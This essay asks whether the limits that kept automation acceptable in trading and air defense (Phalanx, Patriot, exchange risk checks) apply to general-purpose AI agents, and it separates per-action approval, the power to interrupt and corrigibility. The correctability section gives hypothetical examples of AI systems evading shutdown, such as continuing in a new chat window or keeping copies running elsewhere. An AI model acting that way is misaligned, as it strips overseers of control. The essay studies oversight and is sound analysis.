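# Whether the limits on automation in trading, air defense and cyber defense carry over to general-purpose AI agents

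## The question and the terms it needs

Some machines act before anyone could approve what they do. Exchanges match orders in fractions of a second, warships fire automatically at incoming missiles, and security software blocks intruders while the staff are asleep. People who think about AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision, often use these systems as precedents. How far the precedents apply is an open question. On one view, automation in trading and defense stayed within bounds because the machines could take only a few kinds of action, people could write the limits down as numbers, and the need to act quickly was real. General-purpose AI agents can take many kinds of action, and their tasks usually aren't urgent, so trading and defense may be a poor guide to them.

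### A ship's gun and a coding agent

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, a defense official confirmed (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Tollast put the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 kilometers per hour (*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, 2024). At that speed, a missile covers its last mile in about five seconds.

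Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun that the Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire on a target, then check whether the target is destroyed, all without human help. If a crew insisted on approving each burst, it would have to do its share of that work within those five seconds.

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent at the end of the working day to move the billing system to a new database and have the tests passing by morning. That job would be at the long end of current practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that the 99.9th percentile for the length of uninterrupted work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also mentions systems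 of several agents that run on their own for hours.

Suppose the coding agent stops at two in the morning to ask whether it may delete an old table, and an engineer answers at nine. The company loses some hours of work, but the delay doesn't put a ship at risk. However, the agent could do a much wider range of things in those hours than an air-defense gun could. It could delete customer records, publish faulty code, email a supplier or change the settings that govern its own access.

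### Terms for the setting

A *machine-speed domain* is a field of activity in which machines must act before a person could review each action. Missile defense qualifies because a late shot is worthless. A coding agent may write forty lines while a programmer reads one, but its speed does not put it in a machine-speed domain if those lines can wait until morning for review without loss. Deadlines can come from physics, an attacker, or merely a rival who may act first, and some are much stricter than others.

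A *general-purpose agent* is an AI system that pursues goals people set in ordinary language, using many kinds of tools, such as code, browsers, messages and payments. Anthropic notes that the field has no agreed definition of an agent, and uses a broader definition that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A language model whose only tool places stock orders would be an agent by Anthropic's definition, but not a general-purpose one.

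The *action space* of a system is the set of actions it is able to take, whether or not it usually takes them. The Navy's Phalanx gun can aim at missiles and aircraft, fire, and hold fire. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so continuous fire would empty it in about twenty seconds. Twenty seconds of fire at a friendly aircraft would be a disaster, but the Navy knows in advance what kind of disaster to guard against. A coding agent with a command line can run any program it can write or download, and nobody can list those programs beforehand. Cutting off the agent's network access shrinks its action space, and connecting it to a payroll system enlarges it.

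A *measurable limit* is a bound on an action that a computer can check by calculation before the action takes effect, without judging the action's purpose. Trading has many such limits. The essay *Useful Is Not Governable*, by meelod, lists several that automated orders must pass in regulated markets, including caps on order size, credit limits and checks for duplicate orders. If a trader orders *q* shares at price *p* and the firm caps a single order at *L* dollars, the order goes through only if *q* × *p* ≤ *L*. The trader's reason for buying doesn't affect the result. "Do not delete anything the company still needs" is not a measurable limit, because someone has to judge what the company needs.

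General-purpose agents can also have measurable limits, such as a fifty-dollar spending cap or a ban on writing outside one folder. But limits like these can miss serious harm, since a short email to the wrong person can do more damage than any fifty-dollar purchase. According to meelod, a position limit (a cap on how much of an asset a firm may hold) has a clear meaning in trading, but the equivalent for an agent might concern messages, spending, access to sensitive data or irreversible actions, depending on where the agent works.

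Someone also has to enforce a limit, and can do so at a *choke point*, a place that all actions of a given kind must pass through. A broker's gateway to an exchange is a choke point if orders have no other way to reach the market. A company can create one for an agent's payments by routing them all through a single account. It will have more trouble finding one for all of the agent's actions, because the agent may act through email, code repositories, web forms and other agents.

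### Three parts of correctability

*Correctability* is how far people can actually stop, change or overrule a system. It depends on per-action approval, the power to interrupt, and corrigibility, which people often don't distinguish when they discuss "human oversight".

*Per-action approval* means that a person must agree to each action before it happens. A code change can wait for this approval. For example, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

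The *power to interrupt* means that people can stop or redirect a system while it runs. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, has a category built on this power. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input once a person has activated it, but its design must let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A related vocabulary speaks of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches "in the loop" roughly to weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised kind. In the terms used for agents, "in the loop" comes close to per-action approval and "on the loop" to the power to interrupt. (The White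 House ordered an update of the directive in 2026, so these categories may shift.)

*Corrigibility* has no counterpart in the military vocabulary. It is a system's disposition to accept being stopped, changed or overruled. The standard definition comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes: a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the four conditions in that paper. A corrigible agent

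- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

*Human Control* (2023) uses a chatbot to illustrate how a user can have a stop command and still lack control. The chatbot might steer a conversation so that the user never thinks of ending it, or it might respond to the instruction to stop by opening a new chat window and carrying on. The paper therefore requires that an agent not improperly influence the decision to disengage it, and that it fully follow the instruction to disengage.

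People can stop approving each action and still keep the other forms of control. A Phalanx crew does this when it runs the gun in automatic mode but stays ready to switch it off. Corrigibility is barely an issue for the gun, because it has no goals that a shutdown could frustrate. Anthropic found a similar trade among programmers who use Claude Code. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually than beginners do, but interrupt the agent more often.

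The overnight coding agent further shows that approval, the power to interrupt and corrigibility are separate. The engineers stop approving each action when they go home. Whether they can still interrupt the agent depends on practical matters that meelod sets out: who can stop the agent now, what that person can see, which credentials the agent holds and what happens to actions already in motion. If nobody is awake, the power to interrupt is of little practical use. The agent may still be perfectly corrigible, since it halts when someone tells it to at seven and would have halted at three if told.

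The ability to interrupt an agent can also depend on its willingness to be interrupted, which is not true of a gun. Cutting the power stops a gun whatever its software was doing, but an agent with network access and credentials might have copies of itself or unfinished jobs running elsewhere. Depending on the agent's willingness is a problem because, as *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out, a shutdown button is there for when every other assurance has failed, including the assurance that the system follows instructions.

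### Four premises and two conclusions

With these terms the argument against the precedents takes four premises.

1. In machine-speed domains, people gave up per-action approval because the deadlines were shorter than a human decision.
2. They could tolerate the loss because the machines had few possible actions and the limits on those actions were measurable.
3. General-purpose agents mostly work without such deadlines.
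4. General-purpose agents also lack such limits.

American weapons policy supports the claim about deadlines fairly well. A Pentagon directive normally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave too little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. When there is more time, people have sometimes kept the decision even though the machine could act without them. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator must still make the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security.

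Militaries have also removed people from decisions for reasons other than deadlines. The Israeli Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, seeks out and destroys enemy radar transmitters rather than responding to an incoming attack. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Speed is also now an argument for full autonomy. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, holds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told the same reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

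Two reports from advocacy groups support the claim about tolerance. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organization PAX, concedes that defensive guns such as Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, describes the older systems as mostly defensive, often stationary and near their operator, and restricted by "target profiles", the fixed descriptions of what they may engage. Both groups had every reason to object to these systems, so their concession carries some weight.

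It is harder to say why people tolerated the older systems. The reason may be their fixed target profile, which is a measurable limit. But they also fired mainly at incoming projectiles, and the Pentagon's exemption covers only the targeting of equipment, not people. If the public accepted Phalanx because it defends sailors by destroying missiles, then having few actions and measurable limits explains less of that acceptance than the argument needs.

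The claim that agents mostly work without hard deadlines is easier to accept than the claim that they lack measurable limits. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers, with business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce well behind. Little of that work becomes useless if it waits a few minutes for a person, although the figures cover only one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Agents do have some measurable limits, such as spending caps and folder restrictions, so the second claim is defensible only if it means that these limits leave much of the possible harm uncovered.

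The *pressure toward less correctable AI* is the set of incentives that lead people to stop requiring approval, let their ability to interrupt the system weaken, or prefer systems less inclined to accept correction. The claims about deadlines imply that this pressure is weaker for general-purpose agents than it was in machine-speed domains, because nothing forces people to step back. The claims about limits imply that it is also harder to contain, because once people have stepped back, less remains to constrain the system.

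Both can be true, because the strength of an incentive is separate from the means of limiting its effects. The software company could easily keep an engineer on call to approve risky steps. If a manager turns approval off anyway to save money, the company has nothing like the order-size cap to limit the damage.

Either inference can be wrong. The pressure to drop human approval is weaker for general-purpose agents only if deadlines were its main source, and people also drop approval because it is inconvenient or, as the programmer Simon Willison stresses, because constant confirmations tire them. The agents are harder to contain only if nothing else can replace measurable limits, and approval of each action might. An agent that can wait for approval gives its users a safeguard that a gun crew with five seconds to act did not have, provided they keep using it.

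Deadlines and boundaries vary independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Bounded actions, measurable limits | Open-ended actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Deadline too short for a person** | Order matching on an exchange | Cyber defense by general-purpose agents |
| **No such deadline** | Invoice checking | Overnight coding |

Order matching pairs buyers with sellers by fixed rules of price and priority, faster than a person could follow. The Phalanx gun belongs in the same category. An invoice checker compares a bill with the purchase order and delivery record, then passes or flags it, and the work can wait a day. An agent in cyber defense may have to isolate computers, revoke passwords and rewrite code while an intruder is already inside, so it has to act as urgently as Phalanx but can take as wide a range of actions as a coding agent. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons expressly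 excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the exemption that covers Phalanx does not apply to them.

Systems can also move between cells. An overnight coding job gains a deadline if the company's live service fails at three in the morning and customers cannot pay. An invoice checker moves toward the open-ended column when someone lets it email suppliers about discrepancies, and further when it is allowed to release the payments. This is the drift meelod expects of many agents, which begin as assistants and gain powers step by step as someone adds a plugin, connects a database or automates the final click.

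## Deadlines that leave no time for a person to decide

A person can approve an action only if the answer comes while the action is still worth taking. Before that, the person has to notice that there is a decision to make, understand the situation, decide, and press the button or send the reply that lets the machine act. If these steps take *n*, *u*, *d* and *a* seconds, and the action becomes useless after *T* seconds, per-action approval is possible only when

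*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*

In office work, the longest delay is often the time before someone notices the question. The engineer who answered the overnight coding agent may have needed only ten seconds to decide, but she didn't see its question for seven hours.

### A missile at 25 kilometers

A missile that flies a few meters above the sea stays below the horizon of a ship's radar for most of its flight. If the radar first detects the missile at 25 kilometers, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, roughly the speed Tollast gives for Houthi cruise missiles. At 900 meters per second, it arrives in about 28 seconds.

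The crew has less time than that, because its interceptor has to reach the missile. Say the crew wants to stop the missile at least 5 kilometers away, and the interceptor averages 1,000 meters per second. The slower missile reaches the 5-kilometer mark after 20,000 / 300 ≈ 67 seconds. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, so the crew must fire within about 62 seconds. The same calculation for the faster missile leaves about 17 seconds.

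In 62 seconds, an alert officer could plausibly check that the radar contact isn't an airliner and then agree to fire. Seventeen seconds is barely enough for that. If four missiles arrive together, one officer has about 15 seconds per missile if they are the slower type and about 4 if they are the faster type. An officer with enough time to approve one shot may therefore not have enough to approve several, which is presumably why the Pentagon's exemption covers saturation attacks as well as time-critical ones.

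Machines can shorten some of the steps. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, AI can cut the first two steps of the military's decision cycle, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. Even this may overstate how much the machine helps. Software can classify a radar contact in milliseconds, but the officer still needs time to understand the classification, unless he simply trusts it. The piece acknowledges that reviewers give up most of the speed if they redo the machine's work and may add little if they don't.

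A crew can also decide before a threat appears. An officer who switches Phalanx to automatic mode on entering dangerous waters may have hours to make that decision. But the officer is approving a whole class of shots in advance, and nobody approves any individual shot.

### Hard, competitive and self-set deadlines

The missile imposes a *hard deadline*, a time limit set by physics or an attacker, after which acting is useless. A *competitive deadline* exists only because a rival may act first. Organizations also set their own deadlines, as the software company did when it asked for passing tests by morning.

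A deadline is self-set if the organization could move it on its own with little harm beyond the delay. Otherwise, it is competitive if it would disappear if every rival slowed down equally, and hard if it wouldn't.

| Deadline | Could the organization move it alone? | Would it vanish if every rival slowed equally? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-set | Yes | Rivals make no difference | Passing tests by morning |
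| Competitive | No | Yes | Buying a share at an outdated price |
| Hard | No | No | Shooting down a missile |

"Rivals" here means others who are trying to do the same thing, not attackers. If every navy agreed to take ten seconds longer to fire at incoming missiles, the missiles would arrive just as soon. Governments could in principle agree to build slower missiles, but a crew under fire can't make that agreement with whoever launched one. Laws and contracts also set deadlines, such as the date for filing a tax return, but these usually allow days or weeks, which is ample time for a person to give approval.

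A competitive deadline can feel the same as a hard one to those who face it. A trading firm that waits for approval while its rivals don't will lose the trade, even if it knows the deadline is only competitive. The distinction matters to whoever can make rules for all the firms at once, because a common rule can remove a competitive deadline but not one set by an incoming missile.

Arguments about the speed of war often mix hard deadlines with competitive ones. The Cipher Brief piece warns that if an adversary lets machines run the whole cycle, a human review step becomes a structural disadvantage for the side that keeps it. A missile in the air sets a hard deadline. Staff officers choosing targets for next week face a competitive one, because much of their hurry comes from the other side's hurry and would ease if both sides slowed down. However, two enemies have no common authority to enforce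 a slower pace.

### Speed races on the London Stock Exchange

Deadlines in trading are even shorter than in missile defense, and the shortest come from firms racing one another. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago, funds that track the same index still trade elsewhere at the old price for an instant. Anyone who has left an offer to sell at that price is now selling too cheaply, and other firms rush to buy before the seller can cancel. Traders call this "sniping" a stale quote, and economists call it latency arbitrage. All the firms see the same public news, so the fastest one makes the profit.

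Ordinary market data don't show these races, because they record the order that succeeded but not the ones that came too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which Britain's financial regulator obtained under its legal powers. This traffic includes the exchange's notices to firms that their attempts to buy or cancel had come too late. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover all stocks in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British companies, on 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

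The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted at the same time on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade (the others could be trying to cancel), at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. Two messages counted as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. To set the cutoff, the researchers added the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they observed from any trading firm, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

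By this definition, the average stock among the hundred largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message beat the first failure by 79 microseconds on average, and most commonly by 5 to 10. In about 4 percent of races, the firm whose message arrived first lost because the exchange's systems took slightly longer to process it. A person who took one second to approve an order would take more than 12,000 times as long as the average winning margin.

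The races in an average large stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. A typical race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

The worldwide figure is the weakest of these because it extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to very different markets. Under the study's alternative assumptions, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The share of trading volume in races depends on what counts as simultaneous, and rises to 44 percent if a race may last up to 3 milliseconds. Human approval is far too slow under any of these definitions.

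Trading deadlines meet the test for a competitive deadline. If every firm became one second slower, prices would adjust to news one second later, and the same firms could still trade on it. Nothing about the companies whose shares are traded requires a response within microseconds. The history of trading races also suggests that competition sets the deadline. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied price gaps between a futures contract on the S&P 500 and a fund that tracks the index. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, so firms had to act about fourteen times faster, while the typical profit per unit traded hardly changed. In air defense, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, and it doesn't get shorter when other ships buy faster guns.

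The firms couldn't just agree to slow down, though. If they all promised to wait one second, each could gain by waiting slightly less. If the exchange instead delayed every message by exactly one second, the messages would still arrive in the same order and the fastest firm would still win. To end the race, the exchange has to stop rewarding whoever arrives first.

### Replacing the race with auctions

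Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. When two orders offer the same price, the earlier one trades first. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges instead hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second.

1. The exchange collects orders during the interval. Traders can still change or cancel theirs, and they can't see the new orders that others are sending.
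2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and to sell at each price.
3. If supply and demand cross, all trades take place at the single price where they do.
4. Buyers who bid more than that price and sellers who asked for less trade in full. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange shares out what is available, for instance in proportion to the size of each order.
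5. The exchange publishes the result, and the next interval begins.

Suppose a trader has offered 1,000 shares at £10.00 when public news makes them worth £10.05. On a continuous exchange, the first firm to buy them gains £50. In a batch auction, the seller has the rest of the interval to cancel. If she doesn't, the firms that saw the news have to outbid one another for her shares, pushing the price toward £10.05. The seller then keeps most of the £50, and nobody earns much by being fast.

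Speed still matters when news arrives at the very end of an interval, since a slightly slower firm may have no time to respond. But if the fastest firm is 100 microseconds ahead and auctions take place every tenth of a second, its lead matters during only one-thousandth of each interval. That is a poor return on the money firms now spend on speed. In 2010, for example, Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

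Batch auctions every tenth of a second would remove the reward for tiny gains in speed, but they would still leave too little time for a person to approve each order. A firm that took twenty seconds to approve an order would miss 200 auctions, and by then the price would reflect the news. The auctions would have to be minutes apart before firms with human approval could keep up with automated ones, and investors who wanted to trade sooner would have to wait.

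### What happened when Taiwan dropped its auctions

Taiwan's stock exchange once used a system close to the one Budish and colleagues recommend. It matched orders in auctions every five seconds, down from every 25 seconds over the previous decade. On March 23, 2020, it switched to continuous trading. According to Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and to give traders information before a trade as well as after it.

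The change let economists compare the two systems on a single exchange, and they disagree about the result. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents it as a success for continuous trading. In the year after the change, the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled. Citadel Securities also calculates that volatility fell by about 18 percent relative to Hong Kong, and that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. The paper also criticizes the design of batch auctions, because traders can't know whether an order will go through until the auction ends, and because people may exaggerate how much they want if the exchange shares out trades by order size.

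*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with South Korean stocks and found that the Taiwanese stocks became more expensive to trade under continuous trading. The firms offering to buy and sell lost more to traders who traded against their outdated prices, and they passed the cost on. Some other costs fell, but by less, except among the less frequently traded stocks, where the two effects canceled out. Prices did not become clearly more accurate.

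The pandemic hit markets in the same month, so both comparisons depend on how well another country shows what would have happened in Taiwan without the reform. Indriawan and colleagues have the better evidence on trading costs because they measured them from actual trades and quotes, while Citadel Securities estimated them from how much prices moved over two minutes. Citadel Securities also has a stake in the answer because it is a market maker, a firm that profits by continually offering to buy and sell. But its finding about the number of shares on offer could be right even if trading became more expensive, and a reform that leaves fewer shares on offer would hurt investors with large orders.

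Both studies found that trading volume rose. Indriawan and colleagues think this helps explain why exchanges keep continuous trading, since races generate a lot of volume and exchanges' revenue depends on it. An exchange that could remove a competitive deadline may therefore have a financial reason to keep it. In 2021, the American exchange operator Cboe received permission to hold batch auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to run them alongside continuous trading.

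### Deadlines in coding, purchasing and negotiation

When Taiwan's exchange changed its rules, its traders faced a shorter deadline from one trading day to the next, although nothing about the companies whose shares they traded had become more urgent. Deadlines left any one firm no choice but to hand trading decisions to machines, but the market's rules had created the shortest of those deadlines. (Firms also had other reasons to automate. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading clearly lowered costs.) The absence of urgent deadlines for general-purpose agents may therefore not last, because work with no natural deadline can acquire one as soon as somebody rewards the first response.

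Coding agents mostly work to deadlines that the company using them sets and can usually move. An outage of a live service costs money by the minute, but a repair after half an hour is still worth making, so the company can weigh the losses from waiting for approval against the risk of a bad repair. A coding agent faces a hard deadline if an intruder is already in the system, and a competitive one if, say, a software company pays only the first person to report a flaw. Competition between AI developers also rushes programmers, but usually over weeks or months, which leaves time to review a change.

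Ordinary purchasing is even less urgent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents in a simulated online store responded to price, ratings and a product's position on the page. A customer who wants to approve such a choice can do so hours later, and the product will probably still be in stock. But if thousands of people send agents to buy concert tickets the moment sales open, a customer whose agent asks for approval first may get none. The seller could remove the need for speed by taking requests for a day and drawing lots, much as an exchange could by holding auctions.

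Negotiation between agents offers the clearest sign so far that competitive deadlines could spread. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some AI agents represent customers and others represent businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent can search for businesses, message their agents, receive proposals and pay. All the models tested strongly favored the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

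A restaurant owner in such a market might want to approve every offer her agent makes. She may have the best food and the lowest price, but by the time she looks at her phone, the customer's agent has accepted a worse offer from a restaurant that lets its agent answer alone. After losing enough customers this way, she has a good reason to let her agent answer alone too. The deadline arises without anyone deciding that speed should matter, because the customers' agents have a bias toward quick offers, which doesn't serve their customers.

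This was a simulation with invented businesses and 2025 models, so the size of the bias in real markets is unknown, and developers may be able to train it away. Even so, *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents choose among travel bookings, checks for bias toward the first proposal before drawing conclusions about a model's preferences. Until the bias is gone, a customer's agent could collect proposals for ten minutes and then compare them. That would give the restaurant owner time to approve hers, and the customer would probably get a better dinner.

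Some proposed markets for agents reward quality rather than speed. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a system in which AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's request. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers, and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. Agents bid less than the job is worth to them to keep more profit, so the job can go to the wrong agent. In the worst case, such auctions lose about 37 percent of the value that an ideal allocation would produce, although the losses in the paper's simulations were often much smaller.

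But these auctions take place while a user is waiting for an answer. An agent's owner would have no more chance to approve a bid than a trader has in an auction that lasts a tenth of a second. To give owners that chance, the platform would have to hold each auction open longer, and few users would wait several minutes for an answer that another service could give at once.

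## Small sets of actions and measurable limits in trading and air defense

When nobody approves each order in trading or each shot in air defense, people set limits in advance to stop bad ones, and a computer checks every proposed action against those limits. This works better in trading because the order itself contains most of the information the computer needs. An air-defense computer has to identify its target from radar signals, and it can get that wrong.

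### Checking an order by arithmetic

An order to trade shares has four main parts: the instrument (which share), the side (buy or sell), the price and the quantity. The order passes through a broker's gateway on its way to the exchange. Suppose a trading firm's program sends an order to buy 20,000 shares at £4.10 each, and the last trade was at £4.00. The gateway might run five checks.

1. **Instrument.** The share is on the list that the firm may trade.
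2. **Size.** The order is worth 20,000 × £4.10 = £82,000, and the cap for a single order is £100,000.
3. **Price.** The program is offering 2.5 percent more than the last price, and the limit is 5 percent.
4. **Duplicates.** The firm hasn't sent an identical order in the past second.
5. **Total exposure.** The firm already owns 150,000 of these shares and has unfilled orders for another 40,000. With the new order it could end up with 210,000, and the cap is 200,000.

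The order passes the first four checks, but the gateway rejects it because it fails the fifth, which includes unfilled orders in the total. If the gateway counted only the shares the firm already owned, the new order would bring the total to 170,000 and pass. The program could then send a hundred orders of slightly different sizes at the same instant, and every one would pass.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a market access rule in 2010 that requires brokers to run checks of this kind before an order reaches an exchange. With narrow exceptions, brokers must control the checks themselves rather than leave them to the customer. A broker's chief executive must also certify every year that its controls comply with the rule.

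The rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one, and obsolete code on that server kept sending orders for requests that Knight had already filled. The firm made more than four million unwanted trades. The account that received these trades had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders and relied on staff to notice the problem on a screen.

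Knight's limit was fully measurable, but it failed because orders could go out without being checked against it. Like a written instruction, it couldn't block them.

### Engage or hold

An air-defense system has even fewer choices than a trading program. Its computer combines successive radar signals into a *track*, a record of an object's position, speed, altitude and heading. The system can engage the object or hold fire, depending on whether the track matches its target profile.

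A simple profile for defending a ship might tell the system to engage a track only if the object

- is inside the sector assigned to the ship;
- flies faster than 200 meters per second;
- flies lower than 100 meters;
- will pass within 1.5 kilometers of the ship;
- doesn't answer a radio signal that asks friendly aircraft to identify themselves.

Real systems use more elaborate profiles, and militaries keep most of the details secret, but the calculations are similar. If an object is 20 kilometers away and its heading is 3 degrees off a direct line to the ship, it will pass about 1 kilometer from the ship (20 × sin 3°), which is close enough to engage. If its heading is 30 degrees off, it will pass 10 kilometers away, and the system does not fire.

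Speed alone would be a poor way to tell an airliner from a cruise missile. An airliner cruises at about 250 meters per second, not much slower than a Houthi cruise missile, but at a height of some 10 kilometers. Height and speed together distinguish the two in most cases. However, a friendly fighter with a broken radio, flying low and fast toward the ship, also fits the missile's profile.

In trading, a cap on price times quantity limits the amount of money at stake in an order, which is what the broker cares about. In air defense, speed, height and heading are only clues to whether an object is an enemy missile, so a system can apply its profile correctly and still fire at a friendly aircraft.

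### The conditions in Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, exempts supervised defenses such as Phalanx from review by senior officials when they protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases from time-critical or saturation attacks. A separate clause extends the exemption to the defense of remotely piloted and autonomous craft. Officials have to document that a weapon qualifies before formal development and again before the military fields it.

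The exempt weapons remain subject to the directive's other rules. They must be tested realistically against adversaries who adapt, and their operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. They must also complete an engagement within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't must break off or get further input from its operator. The limits on time and area are measurable, and they apply to every autonomous weapon under the directive, whatever its target.

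The directive's best-known requirement is much vaguer. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which no computer could check. The directive relies on testing, review and limits on use, and it leaves room for weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. People often think it requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

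It also limits gradual expansion by requiring a new review when changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside what senior officials approved. For example, a gun approved for ships at sea would need a new review before the military could use it on a city street.

These details come from the January 2023 version of the directive, which may no longer be in force. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, or until early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year from then on, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

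The Pentagon may not always follow its own guidance on AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered a 2021 memo rather than the directive. But a rule that requires a new review when a weapon's surroundings change is of little use unless someone monitors for those changes.

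### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, one in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, believing he was under threat, fired a missile that damaged the radar.

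In both shootdowns, Patriot took an action its rules permitted against an aircraft it had misidentified. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Firing would have been the correct response to either type of missile.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado's loss in 2004. It found several causes.

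- Patriot's profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad. It covered the many types in use around the world, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat, and the descending Tornado fit it.
- The Tornado didn't answer the identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed.
- The battery had poor communications with its headquarters and so lacked a wider picture of what was in the air.
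- The crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A ship's crew would have roughly as long against the slower missile at 25 kilometers, and in principle that is enough time to question a classification. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. So a person could approve each action in this case, but had little to go on except the computer's mistaken classification.

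The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It identified three shortcomings. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. Patriot units shared too little information with other parts of the air-defense network. The Army ran the system largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and trained operators to trust the software.

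Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the whole Iraq campaign, far fewer than in a heavy missile attack, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a rare error was likely to occur somewhere. If there were four million such chances and the system made a fatal mistake in one of every two million, it would shoot down two friendly aircraft. An error rate that would be excellent for most machines was too high when there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

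The board recommended giving operators more control. In effect, it found that the Army had configured Patriot to respond faster than this war usually required, and so had given up human judgment in many cases where operators had time to use it.

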